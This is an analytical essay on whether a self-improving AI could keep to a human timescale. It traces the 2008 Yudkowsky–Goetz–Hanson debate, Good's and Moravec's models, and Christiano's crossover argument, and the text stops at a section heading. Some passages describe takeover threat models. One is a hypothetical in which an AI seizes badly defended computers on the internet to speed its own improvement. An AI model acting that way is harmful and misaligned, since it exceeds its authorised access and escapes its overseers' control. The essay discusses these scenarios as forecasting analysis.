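# "Flatline or FOOM": whether a self-improving AI could keep to a human timescale

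## The 2008 exchange and the ideas behind it

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until they far exceed human ability. Writers on the subject call the period from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff, and they disagree widely about how long it would last. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. The difference matters because people, firms and governments usually need at least months to notice something, argue about it and act.

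In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a blog post called "Hard Takeoff", now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that a self-improving AI should either run out of further improvements quickly or "go FOOM", his phrase for a takeoff too fast for people to follow. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He also admitted that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff.

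A reader named Phil Goetz, commenting as Phil_Goetz6, asked why Yudkowsky didn't just say "I don't know what will happen" if the mathematics was out of reach. Yudkowsky answered that predicting a path and estimating the size of a target are different problems. His example was the asteroid Apophis. One can estimate the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it must pass through to hit Earth, without knowing where it will go. He said his whole analysis just amounted to the claim that the AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects this and his other statements of the idea, including a comparison with temperature. Most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold to live in, and people find the livable range normal only because they have never been anywhere else.

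Goetz replied, "But the AI is tied up with the human timescale at the start." He argued that people would do all the work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, until it reached very high intelligence. Even then it would depend on the human economy for a time, because it would need people to build its parts. He said he was questioning only "the first year or decade".

Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI would not keep to a human timescale, and the argument does not assume that it would. Goetz didn't expect it to stay on that timescale for good either, and had already agreed in the same thread that a time was coming when things would happen too fast for humans. They disagreed about where AI would start, what would keep it there and for how long.

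### Good's explosion

The underlying idea is much older than the blog post. In a 1959 report the statistician Irving John Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, added a rough costing. Suppose someone builds a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense they could probably build one with that of a baby, and a further small percentage would buy the baby Newton. Educate that machine, teach it its own construction, ask it for a larger and more economical successor, and science takes off. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

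The widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

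Good said very little about speed in this argument, and the 1965 passage gives no rate. In the 1962 essay, he expected work on pressing problems, such as those of medicine, to make "giant strides every month", and he explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything yet seen in any science. Monthly strides would be alarming, but slow enough for people to follow in the newspapers, so someone can accept all of Good's argument and still side with Goetz about the first decade.

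Good also assumed that each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the truth of that assumption the central open problem. It depends on the return on reinvestment, which is how much more an AI gains when it uses its latest improvement to improve itself further.

### The debate with Hanson

"Hard Takeoff" was one post in a long exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. The book version keeps only Yudkowsky's and Hanson's comments, so it omits Goetz's reply.

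Yudkowsky claimed that the rise in capability would be fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, with one system outpacing everything else. He noted that most objectors disputed "fast", while Hanson disputed "local". Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson, but took him to expect a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would all speed up together, on a smooth curve like today's economic growth but with a much shorter doubling time. Goetz was therefore making the more common objection, while Yudkowsky and Hanson spent much of their effort on whether the rise would be local.

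### Three shapes of growth

Yudkowsky used the example of a bond that pays $10 a year to explain why he expected a break with the past. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, as if the interest rate rose with the size of the holding.

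In the table, all three cases start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10% a year. The yearly rate of increase is 0.1 in the linear case, 0.1 times the current level *y* in the exponential case, and 0.1 times *y*² in the hyperbolic case.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
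| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After two years, the columns are still nearly identical. The hyperbolic column takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and its value grows toward infinity as year ten approaches. Mathematicians call that point a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so some limit must slow the real growth before then.

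*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), includes people's contribution to research in its equations. Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their own speed, growth is hyperbolic. In the case he thought most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace, and computers add a contribution that gradually overtakes theirs.

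That mixed case contains both sides of the 2008 exchange, with most of Goetz's decade passing before Yudkowsky's FOOM. The unit of time here is the period in which human research alone would double computer speed. On Moravec's formula, the computers' contribution takes about 5.7 of these periods to rise from 1% of the human contribution to the crossover point, where the two are equal. The singularity arrives exactly one period after that. If a period is eighteen months, computers take eight and a half years to catch up, and the singularity follows a year and a half later.

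The numbers depend on the assumption about knowledge and speed, which Moravec called "surely too optimistic". Several weaker assumptions that he tried still led to a singularity. In a follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that growth proportional to any power of the current level even slightly above 1 eventually produces a singularity, though it may be very far off.

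### Three claims that people run together

The claim that "AI could stay on a human timescale" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The keyhole argument is the claim that only a narrow range of growth laws would keep a self-improving AI between stalling and exploding. Goetz doubted this. He thought it convincing only if the process contained no negative feedback, and he wanted "equations worked out with specific numbers". The width of the range also depends on what counts as flatlining. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky describes an AI that would need another fifty years to carry out its planned changes, and he counts it as flatlined. But fifty years is a human timescale, and governments plan pensions over it. If that AI were counted in the middle range instead, the keyhole would be a good deal wider, with no change to the mathematics.

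A different claim is that human-paced steps keep AI in the middle range. These are steps in the improvement loop whose length depends on people, institutions or physical construction. This could be true even if the keyhole is tiny, because AI starts inside the human range, since people build it, whereas an asteroid has to reach its keyhole from outside. The question is then how AI leaves that range.

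One of Yudkowsky's own illustrations shows how much a slow step can matter. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction would have died out without them. Yudkowsky explains that a reactor reaching 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster with the same gain per round. He used the example to illustrate how violently such a system can change, and said he was not arguing from analogy. It supports Goetz just as well, because a slow step sets the pace for as long as the loop cannot close without it.

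Goetz's reply contained two such steps, and one is a stronger objection than the other. Yudkowsky could mostly grant that people do the early work of improving AI, because his argument is about an AI that improves itself. The day after "Hard Takeoff", in a post that he and Hanson reprinted, he allowed that researchers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree, but it was "not ruled out". He did rule out the same smooth climb continuing past the level of a very smart human. Goetz's other point, that even a very intelligent AI must wait for people to make its parts, is the one that conflicts with FOOM, because it applies above that level.

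Another claim is that AI will spend long enough at a human pace for it to matter. That depends on whether people learn anything from the time as well as on its length, and a single year might be enough if the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. Goetz pointed out that waiting for that threshold might give people years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky held that "You can't count on warning, or time to react." Hanson argued that if a foom took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but hardly unheard-of". Both were now assuming a two-year takeoff, and they disagreed about whether anybody would see it.

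Goetz eventually complained that the debate kept switching between these claims. He would say that the escalation up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and Yudkowsky would answer that escalation must eventually become much faster than that. Goetz observed that the context made these statements seem to conflict. He was right that they need not, since both can be true of the same AI.

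### The positions and what divides them

In 2013 Yudkowsky named three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns on reinvestment are too low and AI changes little. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are so high that an AI races ahead on its own. In an "intelligence combustion", the middle case, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up continuously, at a pace that gives people some chance to react. He attributed roughly this middle view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months.

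The main positions today do not match those outcomes exactly. Yudkowsky holds that AI either stalls or leaves people behind. The opposing view is that AI starts at a human pace and speeds up from there without a sudden break. Hanson championed this view in 2008, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the "gradualist torch" has since passed to Paul Christiano, who restated and extended the case in 2018.

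The remaining position is that bottlenecks will keep progress near a human pace for decades. *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a forum discussion of the economist Eli Dourado's views, argues that AI can transform the economy quickly only if bad economic and social policy is not holding growth back, and that in many places it plainly is. One participant pointed out that if bottlenecks stop AI from changing the economy much, the first dramatic change people notice may be an AI that is already capable of taking over. Slow economic growth therefore need not mean a slow takeoff. Goetz belongs somewhere between the gradualists and the bottleneck camp, with an estimate of one decade where the bottleneck camp would say several.

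These positions differ on four questions. The first is how wide the range of growth laws is between stalling and exploding. If it is wide, the keyhole argument fails even without considering manufacturing limits. The second is whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. If it can, an AI could improve a great deal without waiting for the parts that Goetz said people would have to build. The third is how long new chips, laboratories or machines take to make when the AI does need them, and whether a very capable AI could shorten the wait. The fourth is how much of AI research still depends on people, whose working pace put AI on the human timescale.

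## The case that AI either stalls or leaves people behind

Yudkowsky distinguishes an improver that stays the same from one that improves itself. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors for millions of years without becoming much better at improving them. Human brains have since improved technology but have hardly changed. Progress in both cases followed a fairly regular curve. An AI that rewrites its own ways of thinking would become a better improver with every gain, which Yudkowsky describes as "folding in" the curve. He sees no reason to expect its progress to keep following the old one.

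### Folding in the curve

Feedback has to be strong and repeated to have this effect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend hears about compound interest, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, so his total lifetime earnings now grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. Yudkowsky's test is whether an unexpected $10,000 would make the friend get richer faster from then on, which it would only if he regularly reinvests.

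Yudkowsky applied the same test to Moore's law, the trend by which computing power doubles roughly every eighteen months. A commenter had objected that chip designers already use computers, so the feedback loop was closed long ago. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling might take nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines, and seventeen if they had machines from ten years in the future, which would make the loop very weak.

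Now suppose the engineers are themselves programs, running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after takes four and a half, and the speed becomes infinite at month 36. (If they upgraded continuously instead of after each doubling, it would take about 26 months.) When human engineers work for a time *t*, computer speed grows as *eᵗ*. Once the engineers run on the chips, their working time *y* passes at the speed of the chips, so *dy/dt* = *eʸ*. The speed is then 1/(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *C*. This is the hyperbolic growth Moravec had found.

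Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It deals only with faster minds, and he expected better-designed minds to matter much more. He used it to support a weaker claim, that researchers who speed up along with their chips should make faster progress than researchers whose speed stays constant. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once suggested to Yudkowsky, off the cuff, that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the ability of the minds improving them, which would keep Moore's law on schedule. Yudkowsky couldn't see why the two rates should match. If they don't, progress will be faster or slower than the old schedule.

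Folding in doesn't always cause an explosion, though. The outcome depends on how research speed grows with time when the researcher stays the same.

| Speed with a constant improver, after time *t* | Speed once the improver runs on its own results | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| √*t* | *t*/2 | Straight line |
| *t* | proportional to *eᵗ* | Exponential |
| *t*² | 1/(*C* − *t*)² | Infinite at time *C* |
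| *eᵗ* | 1/(*C* − *t*) | Infinite at time *C* |

In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky accepted that the result need not be a "hockey-stick", and said that with sublinear returns the folded version would be slower than the original. In the square-root case, the folded version starts slower, later overtakes the original and never explodes. An AI on that curve would neither stall nor go FOOM. Folding in therefore changes the curve but doesn't determine which way it bends, so Yudkowsky needs separate reasons to think that returns are high.

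### Neutrons that arrive late

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper measures returns with a number from nuclear engineering, the multiplication factor *k*. In a uranium pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies away, and if it is above 1, the neutrons multiply exponentially. For an AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement brings.

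A *k* below 1 gives the "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most hard problems have a vast number of possible solutions, so each step takes several times as much work as the last. An AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself then gains only the natural logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. In Yudkowsky's story of this future, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve little more than one, and it is cheaper to employ people.

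With *k* just above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, despite being full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and someone might reasonably expect similar growth from clever machines. Any one AI would also be tiny beside an economy of seven billion people, so most progress in AI would come from the rest of the world, and no AI would contribute much to its own improvement.

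The "intelligence explosion" requires a high *k* and a short wait between rounds. Yudkowsky specifies a "prompt" *k* well above 1, meaning the AI can improve by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, before anyone builds a new chip factory. He takes the word "prompt" from the Chicago pile of 1942, where the physicist Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the pile down.

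The pile was that slow only because 0.6% of its neutrons emerged late. The prompt neutrons, which emerged immediately, had a *k* of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction by themselves. If their *k* had been 1.0006, the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes in Fermi's pile would have taken 1.4 seconds, by Yudkowsky's figure.

A human-paced step would slow AI progress in the same way, but the protection ends abruptly. If *k* had been a little over half a percent higher, the prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the chain reaction, and beyond that point the delayed neutrons would soon have stopped mattering. Goetz can cite the 28 minutes as evidence, but Yudkowsky can reply that a small increase in *k* would have eliminated them.

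The room for slow growth depends on how much of the return arrives late. If a fifth of an AI's improvement had to pass through factories or laboratories, *k* could rise to 1.25 before the rest became self-sustaining, a far wider margin than Fermi had. Nobody knows the true share. Yudkowsky himself suggested that building new instruments and machines might act as "metaphorical delayed neutrons" and prevent a FOOM over short timescales. But he expected the delay to look fairly short from outside, partly because he thought a very capable AI could use molecular technology to bypass ordinary factories.

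Yudkowsky told the story mainly as a warning about trend lines. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to know what pulling the control rod out another twelve inches would do. Someone who just kept adding bricks and watching the neutron count would have had good reason to expect it to level off again. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood AI as well as Fermi understood his pile.

### The evidence from evolution

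Yudkowsky expects high returns mainly because of the history of the human brain. About 3.2 million years separate the early ancestor *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He argues that if each improvement to a brain were far harder to find than the last, the later step should have taken much longer than the earlier one.

He acknowledges that anyone can pick three fossils to suit an argument, and he has stronger evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking had stopped being useful, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, human brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain design must have made a bigger brain more worthwhile.

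The rate at which mutations spread supports the same conclusion. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance drops to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. Evolution plainly didn't come close to stopping, as it would have if improvements to the brain had become much less useful as they accumulated.

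Natural selection did this blindly, by keeping the mutations that worked. Yudkowsky infers that building better minds gets harder slowly, if at all, over that range. If the mind at each level made the improvements instead, either it would be too weak to make useful changes to itself, or it would make some, become better at making them, and improve faster.

The record could also reflect increasing selection for intelligence, if competition among human ancestors came to depend more and more on brains. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says returns would then look steady instead of accelerating. He finds the record much harder to reconcile with diminishing returns. They could be reconciled if slightly cleverer individuals won outsized rewards, for example because everyone wanted to mate with them, and he allows that this may have happened to some extent.

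Language is a more serious rival explanation. Perhaps people reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't because language lets people pass on what they learn, a gain that comes only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold. AIs could copy whole skills from one another, while people spend years teaching each other. He is "extremely skeptical" that all such thresholds lie in the past. His skepticism seems fair, but it is a judgement about what AI might do, and the fossil record is no longer evidence for it.

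Yudkowsky also has to connect evolution's difficulties with those of engineers. Engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel, so he expects the problem to be easier for them at every stage, though the advantage could be larger at some stages than at others. He imagines engineers taking eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level. This would astonish him, because the human brain shares most of its structure with a chimpanzee's, and it would be strange for engineers to build that much of it and then get stuck on the rest.

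The evolution argument has a larger gap. To predict how quickly an AI would improve itself, we need to know how much work each improvement takes and how much more work a smarter mind can do. Human evolution is decent evidence about the first, up to the human level, but it provides almost none about the second, because earlier species such as *Homo erectus* did not use their intelligence to design their successors.

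The closest evidence on whether a self-improving AI would stall comes from human science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but Yudkowsky thinks real progress has continued at a roughly constant rate. He mostly blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of making many separate brains work as one, and expects an AI to suffer much less from both. In a footnote, he mentions a "less cynical hypothesis" that later discoveries are harder to make. If that is right, a self-improving AI would run into the same problem.

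He had seen this possibility in 2008. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes him as wanting to say that history had already ruled out a soft takeoff, apart from "small conceivable loopholes". One loophole was that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had met accelerating ones. This is roughly the less cynical hypothesis about science, and it doesn't look like a small loophole.

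### Room above the human level, and sudden windfalls

Yudkowsky thinks human minds are far from an ideal design, and that most people's inability to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads is a fair indication of how far. Neurons are also slow, firing between about 2 and 200 times a second and passing signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimates that physics allows thinking at least a million times faster, and at that speed a year of thought would take 31 seconds. He concludes that an AI would have plenty of room to improve beyond people, and he knows of no reason why improvement would suddenly get harder at the human level.

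Goetz could have agreed with all of this, because it concerns how far an AI might eventually improve and leaves open whether that would take fifty years or a weekend.

Windfalls of computing power bear more directly on speed. Adding identical bricks raised *k* in Fermi's pile, because each neutron then had more uranium to hit. More computers could do the same for an AI, since each improvement in its software would apply to more of them. Yudkowsky compares this to a $1 million innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. An AI that gained too little from each improvement to keep improving itself might gain enough once it had more computers.

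In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky describes an AI that would need fifty years to carry out its planned changes, so it speeds up by taking over badly defended computers on the internet or renting more legally. He supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times as fast. That alone would cut the fifty years to five, which people could still follow. His argument relies on the improvements that come after, each of which would speed up the next. In 2013 he saw no good way to estimate how likely it was that more hardware would set off runaway self-improvement.

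The windfall also depends on the AI starting small. If its builders already run it on a large fraction of all available computing power, little is left for it to rent or steal. Yudkowsky couldn't rule this out. He suspected that such an AI would have worse software and so more to gain from rewriting it, but he described himself as "generally uncertain". The question is more pressing now that the leading companies build their AI systems on enormous clusters of chips from the start.

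### Why an AI would leave chip factories until last

Even if new chips take years to make, an AI needn't wait for them if it can improve faster in other ways. Yudkowsky treats this as a choice between investments. An investment that multiplies the AI's ability by 1.001 in an hour is better than one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, provided the AI can reinvest the gains each time, because the hourly gains compound to about 6,300-fold over the year. The AI should therefore improve its own code first, then get more time on existing computers, and leave chip factories until last. For this reason, he denied that his argument depended on Moore's law continuing.

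This is a good answer to the view that AI progress must move at the speed of the slowest input, because a sensible AI would use that input as little as it could. But the figure of 6,300 assumes 8,760 successful hourly improvements in a row. If they ran out after a week, the AI would be about 18% better than when it started, and the factory would look attractive again.

Yudkowsky agreed that changes to the code would hit a ceiling "at some point", but bet that the AI would first become capable enough to find a quick way around human factories. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, has since examined the narrower question of whether better software alone could keep the loop going on a fixed amount of hardware.

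### "Bottleneck or breakthrough"

By 2013 Yudkowsky had restated his view as a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy, in which any particular self-improving mind either gets stuck without outside help, "like all current AIs", or breaks through into a fast intelligence explosion. Minds on the border between the two appear to make slow, steady and significant progress. He thought this border "need not be wide", and that any mind on it would be moving steadily towards FOOM.

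People often put the argument more strongly than this. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later forum post that reintroduces his essay of 1 December 2008, calls the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress "unbelievably low". But a border that need not be wide could still be wide, and a mind drifting across it might take long enough for people to notice.

The words "without outside help" matter even more, because a stuck AI stays stuck only if everyone leaves it alone, and in practice its builders will keep working on it. Yudkowsky himself points out that if an AI can't do useful computer science until it is nearly as good at it as people are, people must keep improving it until it gets there. From outside, this would look like an AI improving at a human pace for years, which fits his dichotomy and is also what Goetz predicted for the early period.

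Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement broadly, to cover the whole process from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. This makes the human-paced years part of the takeoff, whereas Yudkowsky's definition places them before it. Some of the apparent disagreement about speed is therefore about when takeoff begins.

Yudkowsky said that "months or years, or days or seconds" might pass between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. The slow end of that range is on the human timescale. He still expected high returns and a short reinvestment cycle, but he allowed for at least the first year that Goetz was asking about.

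He argued that even slower designs, some of which might need centuries to reach superintelligence, wouldn't matter because a later project with a faster design would overtake them. The fastest project would set the pace of AI as a whole, so a slow leader is little reassurance unless its rivals use similar methods and are waiting for the same chips.

Yudkowsky never claimed to know how fast an AI would go FOOM, and said he could not state that it would do so "at a rate of 120,000 nanofooms per second". He hoped formal models would one day give crude answers to a few questions, including "AI go FOOM", but he expected early attempts to produce the answer "Dunno".

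### Livable temperatures

If nobody can calculate the rate, the claim that it will miss the human range needs other support. In 2008 Yudkowsky supported it with his comparison to livable temperatures. In the 2013 paper he argues more carefully that someone who has no idea where a quantity falls on a wide logarithmic scale should think it unlikely to fall within a factor of three of any particular value.

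That is sound as a general rule, but the human timescale is much wider than a factor of three. Suppose a takeoff could last anywhere from one second to a thousand years, with equal chances for each tenfold step. The chance of it lasting between one month and thirty years would then be about one in four, which is not small. Different end points would give a different answer, and the rule gives no basis for choosing them.

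This comparison has the same weakness as the asteroid comparison, because AI starts inside the human range. A kettle in a kitchen starts at room temperature because somebody filled it from the tap, even though that temperature is rare in the universe. If the heat stays on, the kettle will leave the livable range. Predicting when requires knowing the power of the heating element, and a survey of the temperatures of stars doesn't help.

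Yudkowsky later made a related point about ability, using the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* records his remark that a close result would surprise him most, because the range of human-level play is narrow and a program is unlikely to be within it on a date chosen in advance. AlphaGo won by four games to one. He wrote that AIs had been roughly level with the best human players for "a week in late January".

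He was right that an AI can pass through the human range of skill very quickly. But DeepMind's engineers built AlphaGo over years, at an ordinary human pace, so an AI can pass through that range quickly without improving itself at inhuman speed. People could control the pace of AI development throughout and still have only a week in which AI was their equal. The example therefore counts against Goetz in a way that the temperature comparison doesn't.

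## The case that AI starts at a human pace and speeds up from there

Robin Hanson based his forecast on economic history. In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, he divided the human past into long eras of roughly steady exponential growth. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Under farming the economy doubled about every thousand years, and under industry it has doubled about every fifteen. The move to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the move to industry made it a little over 60 times faster again. Another speedup of similar size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

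Two changes are not many to generalise from, and the pattern alone gives no reason to expect a third. Hanson's reason was machine labour. Today's economy can build machines quickly, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. A company that doubles its equipment without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, because nobody is free to run the new machines. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, factories could turn out labour along with everything else, and the economy would grow as fast as it could copy its own equipment. (Hanson thought the first such workers might be software copies of human brains, but the argument works for any machine that can replace a person.)

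He expected many firms to share the gains, because most innovation consists of small improvements that companies sell to each other or copy. His example in the debate with Yudkowsky was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would make it better at building tools, which was about as close to a self-improving firm as anyone had come. The team did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry, and other companies turned its ideas into products.

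Goetz argued that even a very intelligent AI would be tied to the human economy for a time. Hanson's forecast exposes a weakness in this argument, because the economy itself might speed up. If it doubled every three months, it would be 16 times larger after a year and 256 times larger after two years, and a government might take about two years to pass a law about it. An AI could depend entirely on such an economy and still outpace people. Goetz's argument requires the AI to depend on human workers, but in Hanson's forecast machines replace them.

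The change itself would take some time. Industry took roughly two centuries to replace farming's growth rate with its own, or about a fifth of one farming-era doubling. If the next change took the same fraction of a fifteen-year doubling, it would last about three years.

### The crossover argument

Hanson was writing about the whole economy. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, focused instead on the period just before someone builds an extremely powerful AI. He expected someone to build a slightly worse one first, because that is easier, and expected it to affect the world almost as much. He thought technology had usually followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

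He also gave an economic reason. If a company can raise a fortune to train an AI that could take over the world, then half that money would presumably have been enough six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. That AI would have made its owner enormous profits in those six months, so someone should have noticed the opportunity.

He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement in an online exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021. If an AI can go FOOM in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done it in a month, and that one would have gone first. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers when it is doubling its ability every ten seconds, rather than when it is about as fast as they are.

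A little algebra makes this precise. Let *H* be the effort that human researchers put into improving AI, and let *M* be the effort that AI systems put in, measured in the same units. Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to the two added together:

rate = *c*(*H* + *M*)

With people alone, the rate is *cH*. At the crossover point the AI systems contribute as much as the people do, so *M* = *H* and the rate is 2*cH*, twice the human-only rate, whatever the value of *c* and however the AI works. Before then, *M* is smaller than *H*, so the rate is less than double. If people alone would double the efficiency of AI in a year, at the crossover point it would then be doubling at a rate of once every six months.

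Christiano gave the same numbers in a comment on the 2021 exchange. He expected efficiency to double roughly every year while people did the work, and about every six months once AI did most of it. After that, he expected roughly hyperbolic growth.

To describe what happens on either side of the crossover, the formula also needs an assumption about how much *M* rises when AI improves. In the table, AI effort doubles each time AI efficiency doubles, and people alone would take twelve months for each doubling. With these assumptions, the formula becomes Moravec's mixed case of people and computers.

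| AI effort, compared with human effort | Months this doubling takes | Pace at the end (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 10.2 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 to 1 (crossover) | 7.0 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.0 | 17 |

AI's contribution takes about three years to grow from a sixteenth of the human contribution to the crossover, where the two are equal. The infinitely many doublings after that all fit into the next twelve months. Christiano's version uses rounder numbers, with doublings that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and also adds up to twelve months. His side of the debate is called "slow takeoff", but on these numbers people have about a year between an AI that matches them at AI research and one that far surpasses them.

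If this argument is right, Goetz is correct that AI would start at a human pace, and Yudkowsky is nearly right about how it would end. The argument rules out only a fast phase that comes without a human-paced one before it.

### What could break it

The algebra fixes the pace at the crossover but not how long AI stays near that pace. Suppose AI effort rises about a thousandfold with each doubling of efficiency, instead of doubling. The rate at the crossover is still exactly twice the human rate. But AI now climbs from 1% of the human contribution to all of it in under seven months, compared with 5.7 years when effort only doubles, and the singularity follows about five weeks later. Every quantity still rises smoothly, but the change would seem like a jump to anyone whose institutions meet twice a year.

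Christiano's argument therefore works only if AI becomes useful gradually as well as continuously. He thought it would, because models seemed to get better and more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling of computing power or each year of research. That is a fairly good observation about AI up to 2021, but it doesn't follow from the algebra.

His argument also requires human and AI effort to add together, so that AI can replace people gradually. But research might instead be held back by the work that only people can do. If people must do a tenth of all research work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes ten times as fast as before, and it can't go any faster while people still do that tenth, however good the AI becomes. The limit disappears once AI can do the last tenth. Research would then be going at ten times the human pace when AI takes over, and its pace immediately afterwards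 could be almost anything.

In 2018, Christiano expected that by the time people left a process altogether, they would be improving its results only modestly, so removing them would not suddenly speed it up. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor description of how horses left transport or how people left top-level Go. Neither example settles much, since cars never went through a horse-drawn stage. Whether AI research speeds up suddenly depends on how many research tasks remain hard to automate until the end, and whether those tasks delay the rest.

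Christiano proposed that AI would, at some stage, double the speed of AI research as a whole. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the field's overall output, given whatever bottlenecks really exist. If a human gatekeeper ever became the main bottleneck, he said, the doubling would never happen and he would have been wrong.

Christiano named some other ways he could be wrong. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing, because unused ability would build up in the meantime. A sudden rise in spending could also cause a leap. He attributed AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers, though he thought even that leap amounted to only a few years of ordinary progress. He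 expected no repeat with AI in general, because a newcomer would be competing against an industry that had already invested trillions. But he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

### A test using world output

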